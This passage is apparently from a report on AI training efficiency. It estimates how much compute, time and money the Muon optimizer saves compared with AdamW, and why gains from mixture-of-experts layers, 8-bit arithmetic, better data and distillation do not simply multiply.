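These models show that Muon can work in very large runs, which Jordan and colleagues could not promise in 2024, but they don't show how much compute it saved. Moonshot AI did not train a second Kimi K2 with AdamW for comparison, and developers change the architecture and data as well as the optimizer between models. Developers' decisions to use Muon also aren't independent, since they read each other's reports and may adopt a method because it worked for a competitor. They may also choose Muon for reasons other than its speedup, such as its lower memory use or its tolerance of large batches.

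Adoption still provides some evidence. A failed run of this size is expensive, so a company has probably run private tests before taking the risk. But those tests may have had the same weak baselines as the published ones, and outsiders can't check them. A controlled comparison gives better evidence of the size of the speedup, even at a hundredth of the compute.

### The running example at larger scale

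For large models, the running example assumes a speedup of 1.25. This is halfway between the 1.1 from the first benchmark and the 1.4 from Qiu and colleagues, and within the range that Wen and colleagues measured with Hyperball. At the frontier, 1.0 and 1.4 are both plausible.

With a speedup of 1.25, Muon needs 80% of AdamW's training compute to reach the same pretraining loss, instead of the 52% that Moonshot AI reported. If frontier training compute grows 5 times a year, it increases by a factor of 1.25 in about seven weeks. If the fine-tuning reversal also occurs in large models, the gain in the finished model would be smaller than 1.25 and could disappear.

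## Converting saved computation into time and money

Using 20% fewer FLOPs for pretraining cuts a developer's bill by less than 20%. Developers pay for chips by the hour, and each training step takes longer with Muon than with AdamW. They also use computation for work other than pretraining.

### The extra work of orthogonalization

The rule C ≈ 6ND leaves out the optimizer's own work. With AdamW this hardly matters, because it does only a few operations per weight at each update. Muon multiplies whole matrices. Take a weight matrix whose shorter side is m and whose longer side is n. One Newton–Schulz step consists of three multiplications:

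- XXᵀ takes 2m²n FLOPs.
- Squaring the result takes 2m³.
- Multiplying a combination of these two matrices by X takes another 2m²n.

Since m is at most n, the total is no more than 6m²n, and T steps take no more than 6Tm²n. The rest of the training work for this matrix takes 6 FLOPs per weight and token, or 6mnB for a batch of B tokens. Dividing the first number by the second gives

overhead ≤ T · m / B

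A square matrix reaches this limit. For a matrix four times as long as it is wide, the overhead is three quarters of it.

The NanoGPT speedrun used a model with a width of 768 and batches of 524,288 tokens, so Muon's five Newton–Schulz steps add 5 × 768 / 524,288, or 0.7%, to the training computation. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384 and its batches reached 16 million tokens, so Muon would have added 0.5%. Wider models usually train on larger batches, which keeps the overhead low, but it becomes serious with very small batches. If the speedrun used 4,096 tokens per update, as Akhtar and colleagues did in their language experiments, Muon would add 94%.

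Mixture-of-experts models have a higher overhead than dense models with the same batch size. Orthogonalizing an expert's matrix takes the same work regardless of how many tokens reach it, so B has to be the expert's share of the batch. In Nemotron-3-Nano, this is about 1.2 million of the batch's 25 million tokens. The shorter side of an expert's matrices is 1,856, so the overhead would be at most 0.8% with five steps. Khona and colleagues used 16 steps, which raises the limit to 2.5%.

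Orthogonalization's share of training time can be quite different from its share of FLOPs, because time also depends on how fast the chips do these particular multiplications and how long they wait for data. Jordan and colleagues claim that Muon adds less than 3% to training time, but *Gram Newton-Schulz* (Zhang, Amsel and colleagues, 2026) reports that orthogonalization takes 2% to 17% of the total time, depending on the batch size, the number of chips and how they divide the work.

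Better software can shorten orthogonalization. The usual program does ten of its 15 multiplications on the full rectangular matrix. It also computes every entry of symmetric matrices, although half would be enough. Zhang and colleagues rearranged the calculation so that most of it uses the smaller m × m matrix XXᵀ. The result is the same in exact arithmetic, but in 16-bit arithmetic their first version built up rounding errors until training broke down. They fixed this by recomputing XXᵀ partway through the calculation. The final version cut orthogonalization time by 40% to 50%, with almost no change in the quality of the trained models. This saves 7% to 8.5% of the total time in a run that spends 17% of its time on orthogonalization, but at most 1% in a run that spends 2%.

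### Splitting the work across chips

Large runs use hundreds or thousands of GPUs, the graphics processors that most developers use for training. In the most common arrangement, data parallelism, each GPU processes a different part of the batch, and the GPUs then combine their gradients. Each GPU also stores only part of the optimizer's averages, which saves memory.

With AdamW, the weights can be split across GPUs at any point. Each weight's update depends only on that weight's own gradient and running averages, so a GPU can update any slice by itself. The GPUs then exchange the new weights before the next step. With Muon, each entry of the update depends on the whole matrix being orthogonalized, so a GPU that holds only half of a matrix can't compute that half of the update by itself.

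A simple but wasteful solution is to send the complete momentum matrix to every GPU. Each GPU orthogonalizes the whole matrix and keeps only the slice it needs, so a group of 256 GPUs does the same calculation 256 times.

NVIDIA's layer-wise distributed optimizer avoids the repetition by giving each GPU some complete matrices instead of slices of all of them. Each GPU collects the full gradients for its own matrices, orthogonalizes their momentum and sends the updated weights to the others. Because matrices differ in size, some GPUs get more work and the others have to wait for them. Khona and colleagues reduce this imbalance by sorting the matrices by size and assigning them to the GPUs in turn. Their software also sends the new weights in portions, so the GPUs can begin the next step with the first layers while the weights for later layers are still arriving.

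The largest models add a complication called tensor parallelism, in which several GPUs share a single weight matrix because it is too large or too slow for one. NVIDIA's software offers three ways to run Muon in this case:

- In duplicated mode, the GPUs exchange their parts of the momentum once, and each orthogonalizes the whole matrix. This suits small matrices, for which communication takes longer than computation.
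- In distributed mode, the GPUs share the computation but have to exchange results at every Newton–Schulz step. This suits large matrices.
- In blockwise mode, each GPU orthogonalizes only its own part. This needs no communication, but the result differs from orthogonalizing the complete matrix.

Blockwise mode is therefore a slightly different optimizer, so a speedup measured with the complete matrices may not apply to it.

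Muon has an advantage in memory because it stores one number per weight, while AdamW stores two. In *Reproducing & Validating Distributed Muon (MoonshotAI)*, a developer reports that Moonshot AI's distributed version needed half of AdamW's optimizer memory and 57% of its communication, and that the optimizer added 1.1% to the training time. The test used only four GPUs, so it is weak evidence for clusters of thousands, where communication is much harder.

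### Measured throughput

NVIDIA has published throughput figures for a model of realistic size. It ran Kimi K2 on 256 of its GB300 GPUs and Qwen3-30B-A3B on eight, and measured how many trillion FLOPs each GPU performed per second:

| Model | AdamW | Muon, model only | Muon, optimizer | Muon, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 1,051 | 1,029 | 51 | 1,080 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 713 | 686 | 35 | 721 |

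Counting all FLOPs makes Muon look faster than AdamW, but that count includes orthogonalization, which AdamW doesn't need. Only the FLOPs spent on the model itself move the run toward completion. By that measure, Muon processed tokens 2.1% more slowly than AdamW on Kimi K2 and 3.8% more slowly on the smaller model.

The optimizer's 51 is 5% of the model's 1,029, ten times the overhead calculated for Llama 3.1 405B. Kimi K2's many experts are a likely reason, and the batches in this short test may also have been smaller than in a real run. NVIDIA sells the chips and wrote the software, so it had a strong incentive to use good settings. The figures show what a well-optimized program can achieve on 256 GPUs. A less optimized program or a cluster of many thousands of GPUs could do worse.

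*Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (Li, Han and colleagues, August 2026) reported a much worse result with the same number of GPUs. The researchers trained image generators with 1.3 billion to 15 billion parameters at Meta. These were diffusion models, which make an image by removing random noise in many small steps. After the same number of training steps, Muon had a lower loss than AdamW at every size. Its best images also scored 12.9% to 19.1% better on a measure of how closely generated images resemble real ones.

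AdamW reached intermediate losses in less time than Muon at all four model sizes, although Muon ended with a lower loss. The optimizer took up 41% to 45% of the time in each Muon step. On the smallest model, a Muon step took 1.87 times as long as an AdamW step, so Muon had to reach a given loss in 53% of AdamW's steps to finish at the same time. The 52% that Moonshot AI originally reported would have saved almost no time.

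Most of the difference from NVIDIA's result probably comes from how the GPUs shared the work. Meta's program used the wasteful method, in which every GPU gathers the full momentum and repeats the same orthogonalization. The models and chips also differed, but a large overhead like this is mainly a software problem that developers can fix.

Li and colleagues reduced Muon's overhead by orthogonalizing the momentum only at every third step. At the other steps, their optimizer rescales each row of the momentum to a fixed length, which needs very little communication. This made the average step 16% to 24% shorter than with ordinary Muon, but on the smallest model a step still took 1.42 times as long as with AdamW. The best images from each run were about as good as ordinary Muon's, or better. But at the end of training, the 9-billion-parameter model scored 8% worse than with ordinary Muon, so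 the shortcut may reduce quality.

### Finishing sooner with larger batches

A developer can also shorten a run by using more GPUs, but keeping them all busy normally requires a larger batch. As long as the batch is fairly small, doubling it halves the number of updates needed to reach a given loss, because averaging over more tokens gives a more accurate gradient. The total number of tokens stays the same, so twice as many GPUs finish in half the time at the same cost.

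This works only up to the critical batch size. Beyond it, the gradient is already accurate enough that more tokens per update help less and less, so the run needs more tokens in total. One simple way to describe this is with a power law:

number of updates ∝ B^(−q)

number of tokens ∝ B · B^(−q) = B^(1 − q)

The number of training steps is proportional to B^−q, where B is the batch size. Below the critical batch size, q is 1, so the number of tokens doesn't depend on B. Above it, q is less than 1, so larger batches need more tokens. If we assume q is 0.5, doubling both the batch size and the number of GPUs reduces the training time to 71% of the original but raises the cost by 41%.

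An optimizer that works better with large batches therefore gives developers more room to trade money for time. Shah, Polloreno and colleagues (2025), at the company Essential AI, measured this in *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* by training models with 500 million parameters at 13 batch sizes from 128,000 to 16 million tokens. They used 8 chips for the smallest batches and 128 for the largest, and plotted the time each optimizer needed to reach a target loss against the number of chips. With any given number of chips, Muon reached the target sooner, on both web text and Python code.

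They also compared how many tokens the two optimizers needed:

R(B) = tokens AdamW needs / tokens Muon needs

In experiments with 1-billion-parameter models, R, the number of tokens AdamW needs divided by the number Muon needs, stayed above 1 and either rose or held steady as the batches grew. If Muon's only advantage were a higher critical batch size, R could rise for a while and then fall back once both optimizers were past their limits. In one comparison, both optimizers used tokens most efficiently with batches of up to 3.5 million tokens, so their critical batch sizes looked the same. Beyond that point, AdamW's token requirement grew much faster than Muon's.

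Muon needed 10% to 15% fewer tokens than AdamW, a data speedup of 1.11 to 1.18, which agrees well with the range of 1.1 to 1.3 from the careful comparisons at about a billion parameters. The evidence is limited because the largest model had 4 billion parameters and the team reused settings from smaller models for the larger ones. They also measured token counts at several target losses along the same runs, so some of the counts come from before the learning rate had fully decayed. NVIDIA's runs with batches of up to 75 million tokens are consistent with this result at a much larger scale.

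Muon's token savings lower the cost of training, while its tolerance of large batches mainly saves time. Suppose a run takes 10,000 GPUs 100 days. If Muon allows the developer to double the batch size without needing more tokens, 20,000 GPUs can finish in 50 days. Both runs use a million GPU-days, so the rental cost is the same, but the developer gets the model 50 days earlier if it can get twice as many GPUs.

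### From FLOPs to dollars

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula to estimate what a run costs:

cost = FLOPs / (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

The peak speed is the most FLOPs per second the chip can perform, and utilization is the fraction of that speed the run achieves. The 3,600 converts seconds into hours. Denain and Wu use a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOPs per second for the H800, a version of NVIDIA's H100 with slower connections between chips. They assume a utilization of 15% to 35% in pretraining and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per hour.

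Kimi K2 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. On H800s, the formula gives 2.4 million GPU-hours and $3.6 million under the most favorable assumptions, and 5.6 million GPU-hours and $17 million under the least favorable. The cost estimates differ almost fivefold for the same computation. A developer with poorly organized hardware can therefore lose far more than Muon saves. An outsider who knows only the FLOPs can't tell from the estimated price whether the optimizer helped.

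The best-known stated cost of a training run is the $5.6 million that the Chinese company DeepSeek gave for its model DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. The run used 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours, which comes to $2 per hour. Training 37 billion active parameters on 14.8 trillion tokens takes about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the 6ND rule, which means the chips ran at 33% of their peak speed. The stated cost is therefore plausible. If a better optimizer had made the whole run 1.22 times as efficient, it would have cost about $4.6 million, a saving of $1 million.

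The GPU-hours of the final run account for the entire $5.6 million, so the figure can't be the full cost of developing the model, although many readers took it that way. DeepSeek noted that it had left out earlier research and experiments.

### What the price of a run leaves out

Before a final run, a company tries out ideas at smaller scales, generates training data and trains models that it never releases. Some jobs also fail. Denain and Wu estimated how much of this spending goes to final runs, counting both pretraining and post-training of released models. For the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5, they took total spending from the documents that both published when they went public in January 2026:

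| Company | Period | Spending on R&D compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The totals are more reliable than the shares, because Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of most final runs with the formula above. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without that model, the share falls to about 12%. Z.ai's total covers only rented computing services, not the company's own hardware. Final runs would still be a minority of the spending even if these estimates were off by a factor of two.

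If DeepSeek's share had been between OpenAI's and MiniMax's, its $5.6 million final run would imply $25 million to $58 million of total R&D compute. This is only an illustration, since DeepSeek has not published its total and the shares cover all the models a company released in a period.

Tuning is one reason the preparation costs so much, and a developer who switches to Muon has to repeat some of it. Shah and colleagues trained a model with 3.7 billion parameters for 100 hours on 128 of Google's TPU chips. Trying every combination of eight learning rates and eight weight decay values at that size would have taken 64 such runs, or about 820,000 chip-hours. That is almost 30% of the GPU-hours for DeepSeek-V3, a vastly larger model, though the chips are different.

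They avoided this by searching a broad range of settings on a narrow model, then searching more finely on wider ones. Each doubling of the width made a run take about four times as much computation, so they tried about a quarter as many combinations of settings to keep each stage's total roughly constant. The final run then takes between 20% and 99% of the combined computation for tuning and training, depending on how far a developer continues the search.

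The money saved by a shorter run also depends on whether a company rents or owns its GPUs. A rental price spreads the cost of buying the chips over all their users, while an owner pays in advance. DeepSeek-V3's run would take 58 days on 2,000 GPUs. If each GPU and its share of the servers and network cost an assumed $40,000, the cluster would cost $80 million, about 14 times the stated price of the run. When a better optimizer shortens a run, a company that rents can return the GPUs early and pay less, but an owner saves only some electricity unless it finds another use for the free hours.

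AI companies also pay for staff and for the computation to serve users. Epoch AI, drawing on reporting by The Information, puts Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 at about $9.7 billion, of which $4.1 billion went to training models. In another analysis, Epoch AI found that OpenAI used roughly half of its computing capacity in 2025 for research and training and the other half for serving users. Muon doesn't directly reduce the computation for serving users, because a model of a given size needs the same computation to answer a question whichever optimizer trained it.

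### The running example as a share of the budget

With the assumed speedup of 1.25 for large models and NVIDIA's throughput for Kimi K2, the speedup in GPU-hours is

1.25 × 1,029 / 1,051 = 1.22

Pretraining with Muon therefore takes about 82% of the GPU-hours it takes with AdamW. With the figures for Qwen3-30B-A3B, it would take about 83%. With the overhead that Meta measured on its smallest model, it would take about 50% more GPU-hours than with AdamW.

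If only a fraction p of the computation gets a speedup s and the rest stays the same, the speedup of the whole is

1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Speeding up one part of a job speeds up the whole job by less, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Suppose pretraining makes up 60% of a model's training compute and post-training the other 40%, and Muon speeds up only pretraining, by a factor of 1.22. Training as a whole then speeds up by a factor of 1 / (0.4 + 0.6 / 1.22) = 1.12, so it takes 89% of the original GPU-hours. Frontier training compute grows by a factor of 5 a year, so it grows by a factor of 1.12 in less than four weeks.

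The result depends strongly on p:

| Share of computation that Muon speeds up | Speedup of the whole |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.19 |
| 60% | 1.12 |
| 30% | 1.06 |
| 6% | 1.01 |

The last row applies to a company's entire R&D compute if final runs make up 10% of it, pretraining is 60% of those runs, and nothing else gets faster. That last assumption is too pessimistic, because many of the experiments are small pretraining runs that would also benefit from Muon. If pretraining of all kinds made up 60% of R&D compute, the speedup would again be 1.12.

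Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025. If all of that had gone to compute, with 60% of it for pretraining with AdamW, a pretraining speedup of 1.22 would have saved about $440 million. That is 11% of the spending on training and less than 5% of the company's total expenses.

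## Adding up gains from several training methods

Developers rarely change only the optimizer. DeepSeek-V3, whose final training run had a stated cost of $5.6 million, combined several savings. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes mixture-of-experts layers, 8-bit arithmetic, a compressed form of attention that uses less memory, training the model to predict several tokens at once, a schedule that lets GPUs exchange data while they compute, and distillation from R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model.

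These methods reduce training costs in different ways. Mixture-of-experts layers, like Muon, reduce the FLOPs needed to reach a given loss. Eight-bit arithmetic makes each FLOP cheaper without changing the number needed. Distillation relies on computation already done in another run.

### Mixture-of-experts layers

Because a mixture-of-experts model uses only a few of its experts for each token, it can have far more parameters than a dense model for the same compute. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained over 300 models at the Chinese company Ant Group to measure how much compute this saves. As a test, they then trained Ling-mini-beta, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters per token, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same 1 trillion tokens. Ling-mini-beta used about 7.2 times less compute than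 the dense model. Their final losses differed by about 0.01, and Ling-mini-beta averaged 45.5 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 44.0 for the dense model.

The paper is inconsistent about which model had the lower final loss. If it was the dense model, the speedup is a little smaller. At an assumed loss of 2.0 and with Moonshot AI's exponent of 0.054, a loss gap of 0.01 corresponds to about 10% of the compute, which would reduce the speedup from 7.2 to about 6.5.

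The gain also depends on the size of the run. For a model that activates 3.1% of its experts, Tian and colleagues' fitted formula gives a speedup of about 4.6 at 10^20 FLOP and 7.2 at 10^22. Other estimates range from 2 or less to 20. Gundlach and colleagues took the low value from older comparisons, and Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites the high one, which is for 10^20 FLOP. Tian and colleagues think the high estimate is partly due to tuning, because the study behind it used the same hyperparameters in all its experiments. Its models also activated a smaller share of their experts.

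All these figures count FLOPs, but a mixture-of-experts model gets fewer useful FLOPs out of each GPU-hour than a dense model because its experts sit on different GPUs and tokens must travel between them. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) at Amazon estimated this slowdown for 512 GPUs in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*. The design with the smallest share of active parameters had the lowest predicted loss, but took 1.70 times as long per FLOP as the design with the largest share. Dividing the experts into smaller ones could raise the time per FLOP to 2.66 times that of the design with the largest experts.

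These estimates come from a performance model. When the Amazon team checked the model against real runs, its predictions of GPU utilization were off by 9% to 13% on average. If the full 1.70x penalty applied to Ling-mini-beta, which is only an assumption, its speedup would fall from 7.2x in FLOPs to 4.2x in GPU-hours.

### Arithmetic with fewer bits

Most training programs do their matrix multiplications with 16-bit numbers. An 8-bit number takes half the memory, and recent NVIDIA chips can multiply 8-bit numbers about twice as fast. But 8 bits can represent only a narrow range of values with little precision.

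DeepSeek limited the damage in three ways, according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025):

- It used 8 bits for most matrix multiplications but kept higher precision for sensitive parts such as the embeddings, the output layer, the routers and attention.
- It gave small groups of numbers, such as blocks of 128 by 128, their own scaling factor, so that one extreme value would not spoil the precision of a whole matrix.
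- It regularly moved partial sums to 32-bit numbers, because rounding errors build up when a chip adds many products.

DeepSeek tested the method on models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters before using it in DeepSeek-V3. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports a relative accuracy loss of less than 0.25% compared with 16-bit training. If this refers to the training loss, making up for it would take up to 5% more compute, again with an exponent of 0.054. The time saved is probably much larger. If we assume that the affected multiplications take 70% of each training step and run twice as fast, the step is 1.54 times as fast, or about 1.47 times after allowing for the lower accuracy.

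NVIDIA has since tried 4-bit numbers. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) compares 4-bit and 8-bit training of a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. The 4-bit loss stayed close to the 8-bit loss, with a small gap late in training, and most benchmark scores were comparable. The gap might widen in a longer run. Evidence on larger models is also missing, since *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026), which compares several 4-bit methods, covers only medium-sized models too.

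### Balancing parameters and data

A developer can also waste compute by choosing the wrong model size. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into more parameters, a rule known as Kaplan scaling after the paper's first author. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. Their rule is known as Chinchilla scaling, after the model they trained to test it.

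Gundlach and colleagues calculated the difference with DeepMind's fitted loss formula:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

In this formula, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. With 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, Kaplan scaling gives a model with about 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens, for a loss of 2.22. The formula's best split of the same compute is 5.8 billion parameters and about 370 billion tokens, for a loss of 2.12. A developer who split compute optimally could reach a loss of 2.22 with 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP, so the speedup is 3.7×.

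The same calculation gives about 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP and 18 at 10^24. It assumes that developers would have followed the old rule exactly, but Gundlach and colleagues caution that nobody knows which rule many of them used. A developer can also make this saving only once, so one who already splits compute well has nothing left to gain from it.

### Better data

Filtering removes duplicates, spam and badly written pages, so the model spends more of its training on useful text. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compared this gain with the gain from better models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han chose one public training recipe and one public text collection. They then trained small models on combinations of these recipes and collections, using up to 10^19 FLOP.

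Losses on different texts aren't comparable, so the study compared models by their average score on ten fairly easy tests. Models trained on 2025 data reached the same score as models trained on 2019 data with 12.0 times less compute. Newer model recipes, which include optimizer changes, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7.

The factor of 12 depends heavily on the tests used. The Pile, one of the collections, added scientific papers, computer code and legal texts, and models trained on it scored worse than models trained on the 2019 collection. The tests mostly use ordinary English web prose, so they measure little of what models learn from the added texts. Gundlach and colleagues cite a larger comparison, at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP, in which most of the older web collections were within a factor of 3 of each other.

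Filtering may also help large models less, because they can learn from almost any text, while small models have little capacity to waste on bad text. Strict filtering leaves less text, so the developer has to repeat it. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which claims that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all.

Synthetic data is text that a model writes or rewrites for training, often to teach particular skills. It can supply good examples where natural ones are scarce. Patel and Han did not test it, so their factor of 12 does not measure its value. Generating the text also takes compute. A model with 37 billion active parameters, like DeepSeek-V3, needs about 7.4 × 10^22 FLOP to write a trillion tokens, roughly 2% of the compute used to train it.

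### Distillation and the cost of the teacher

In distillation, the larger model, or teacher, can give the smaller one, the student, a probability for every possible next token, which contains more information than the single token that actually came next. An early example is DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's language model BERT. Epoch AI's newsletter reports that it kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and took 3% of the compute used to train BERT. BERT itself probably reached 97% of its final capability well before the end of its training, so the speedup at equal capability is smaller than the 33-fold difference in compute.

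The 3% also excludes the cost of training the teacher. If BERT's training costs 100 units, the first student brings the total to 103. With ten students, the total is 130, or 13 per student. Distillation therefore saves a lot when many developers use the same teacher or when the teacher is needed anyway. Training a new teacher for a single student would save nothing. Similarly, DeepSeek-V3's stated cost includes using R1's output but not developing R1.

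### Why the gains don't simply multiply

Multiplying the savings from several training methods gives the correct total if each method saves the same proportion whatever the others do, and if all the figures use the same unit, baseline and size of run. These conditions rarely hold. For example, if Muon is reported to save a factor of 1.25, mixture-of-experts layers a factor of 7, and 8-bit arithmetic a factor of 1.5, the three together may not save the factor of about 13 that multiplying gives.

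Two methods may fix the same problem, in which case adding the second brings little further gain. In the NanoGPT speedrun, for example, Hyperball made AdamW 1.15 times as fast, and tuned Muon was 1.69 times as fast as AdamW. If these gains multiplied, tuned Muon with Hyperball would be about 1.95 times as fast as AdamW. The measured speedup was 1.69, so Hyperball added nothing to tuned Muon in that contest.

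Methods can also make each other easier to use. *Dion3* (2026) attributes part of Moonshot AI's success with Muon to its model design. The company's mixture-of-experts models consist mostly of small matrices, which take little compute to orthogonalize, and its way of dividing the model across GPUs also happened to divide Muon's work well. The speedup in GPU-hours might be lower for a dense model of similar size, or if the work were divided differently.

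An analyst can also count one gain twice. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) describes a company that buys chips with faster low-precision arithmetic and then adapts its training to use them, cutting costs by a factor of 1.3. This could be counted as better hardware or as a better algorithm. An analyst who multiplies a hardware trend by an algorithm trend may count it in both and get 1.69 instead of 1.3.

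Byrnes also tried to break down a real saving. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, while training nanochat, a recent small model that matches it on one set of tests, cost $73. He suggests that this 600-fold drop could be the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from software optimization and 8 from better data. Three of these factors are his guesses, and many other combinations would also multiply to 600. He presents the breakdown only as a quick plausibility check.

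### Gains measured one at a time and together

The most direct test of whether gains multiply is *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the November 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues that supplied the definition of the speedup function f(C). The MIT team looked for the inventions behind a much larger estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues, who had concluded in 2024, from a dataset of historical models, that pretraining became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

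They began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system at a time. They took a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped one component for an older or rival version, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach a loss of 5.3:

| Change | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Normalizing before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of SGD | 1.67 |
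| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU, the function applied inside feed-forward layers | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm instead of layer normalization | 1.09 |
| Different learning-rate schedules | Less than 1.05 |

None of these changes reached a factor of 2. The team then tested what they were worth in combination. They built a "Retro Transformer" with the older activation function, normalization, position encoding and learning-rate schedule all at once, and compared it with the modern one. They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the older type of network. The table adds the result of Patel and Han, whose joint gain for models and data comes to about 15 over six years:

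| Comparison | Separate gains multiplied | Gain measured together |
|---|---|---|
| Retro to modern Transformer | 3.55 | 1.33 |
| LSTM to modern Transformer | 21.7 | 7.9 |
| Models and data, 2019 to 2025 | 44 | 15 |

Gundlach and colleagues compare removing one modern component from a Transformer to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T, because the old engine doesn't fit the other parts. Removing the component may likewise hurt performance by more than the component contributes on its own, so adding up the results of such experiments would exaggerate the total gain. They offer this as a hypothesis and did not test it separately.

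The size of the shortfall is uncertain. The 1.33 comes from curves fitted to models of several sizes. When the team compared individual training runs, the modern Transformer was 2.7 times as efficient as the Retro version, much closer to the predicted 3.55. The same method gave 5.9 for the comparison with the LSTM, even further below 21.7. The team also tuned only the learning rate in the ablations, starting from three values.

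Patel and Han instead interpret their results as showing that the gains from models and data are mostly independent, because a simple sum of the two effects explained 88% of the variation in test scores. The other 12% includes noise but could also include a systematic shortfall when the newest model is trained on the newest data. The gap between 44 and 15 suggests such a shortfall, though both figures have measurement error.

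### Rebuilding the 22,000-fold gain

The ablations left most of the historical progress unexplained. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the 7.9-fold gain from their ablations by rough estimates from other studies: 2 for mixture-of-experts models, 3 for data and 1.6 for tokenizers, which split text into tokens. The result was about 76, almost 300 times smaller than the historical gain of 22,000.

Their explanation is that the scaling curves of the LSTM and the Transformer diverge, so a comparison of tiny models captures only a small part of the difference at the compute levels of 2023. The team extended both curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, its estimate of a typical budget for notable models in that year, and rebuilt the total from three parts:

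- The change from the LSTM to a Transformer that follows Kaplan scaling contributes a factor of 352.
- The change from Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling contributes 3.7.
- Everything else contributes 2.6, after a reduction for overlap. Most of this is the assumed factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models.

Together they make pretraining about 3,360 times as efficient, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. The two changes that depend on scale contribute about 1,309 of the total. Because the factors multiply, their share has to be calculated with logarithms:

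log(1,309) / log(3,360) = 0.88

So 88% of the reconstructed progress, measured this way, comes from two changes. The move to the Transformer alone accounts for 72%.

This also means that measured progress depends on the starting point. For example, a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers might differ only in training compute, which grows each year, and each might be twice as efficient as a dense Transformer of its size. The series shows no progress when compared with dense Transformers, because the gain is always a factor of 2. Its efficiency seems to rise every year when compared with LSTMs, but only because larger runs benefit more from the Transformer architecture, which was invented in 2017.

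### How far the reconstruction can be trusted

The total depends on a very long extrapolation. The Transformer experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP and the LSTM experiments below 10^17, so the reconstruction for 2023 extends them by four to five orders of magnitude, a range over which the pattern could easily change. An earlier version of the study extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP and reached a total of more than 20,000, which Epoch AI's newsletter called a heroic extrapolation.

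Small changes in the slopes have a large effect on the total. Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger while keeping the curves fixed at 10^16 FLOP, which is within the range of their experiments. The total then ranged from 485 to 35,860, compared with the estimate of 22,000. Two changes still accounted for most of the progress in all of these tests.

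The LSTM's slope is the weakest input, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers but have published little on scaling LSTMs. If better settings for large LSTMs exist, the curves may diverge less. Matching the 22,000 estimate would not prove the reconstruction right, because that estimate also has large statistical problems.

The study also leaves out important sources of progress. It includes no experiments on data, doesn't cover post-training, and ends in 2023, before reasoning models. Better data could account for much of the remaining factor of 6.5. But the 12-fold gain that Patel and Han found can't be used directly here, because it covers different years and is based on test scores rather than loss.

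The factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models may be too low for current designs and may not be constant. Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses Tian and colleagues' results to argue that the gains also grow with scale. In theory, the gains could either grow or stay constant. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) describes conditions under which adding experts mainly shifts the scaling curve and leaves its slope unchanged. Current designs date from after 2023, so they can't explain the historical gap, but they make it more likely that scale-dependent gains continue.

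### A single shift or a steeper curve

Muon came too late to be included in the MIT study. The closest evidence comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who found nearly parallel scaling curves for AdamW and SGD. If Muon behaves the same way, it shifts the curve once, and developers get the same saving in every later run.

The comparison provides limited evidence about Muon. The team found it nearly impossible to scale up training with SGD at batch sizes above 128 sequences, so the experiment could not cover very large batches, where Muon's advantage is especially clear. SGD's training was also less stable than AdamW's.

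The difference between a shift and a steeper curve becomes very large at the frontier. Suppose Muon's speedup is 1.25 at 10^21 FLOP and changes in proportion to C^δ, where C is the compute AdamW needs. All the values below are calculated from this assumption:

| δ | Speedup at 10^21 FLOP | At 10^24 | At 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 1.25 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.05 | 1.25 | 1.77 | 2.49 |
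| 0.28 | 1.25 | 8.7 | 60 |

The last row uses the slope that Gundlach and colleagues found for the change from LSTMs to Transformers. Nothing suggests that Muon is in this class. Experiments by Wen and colleagues and by Qiu and colleagues put δ between about −0.05 and zero, and the runs with larger models make a steady decline unlikely.

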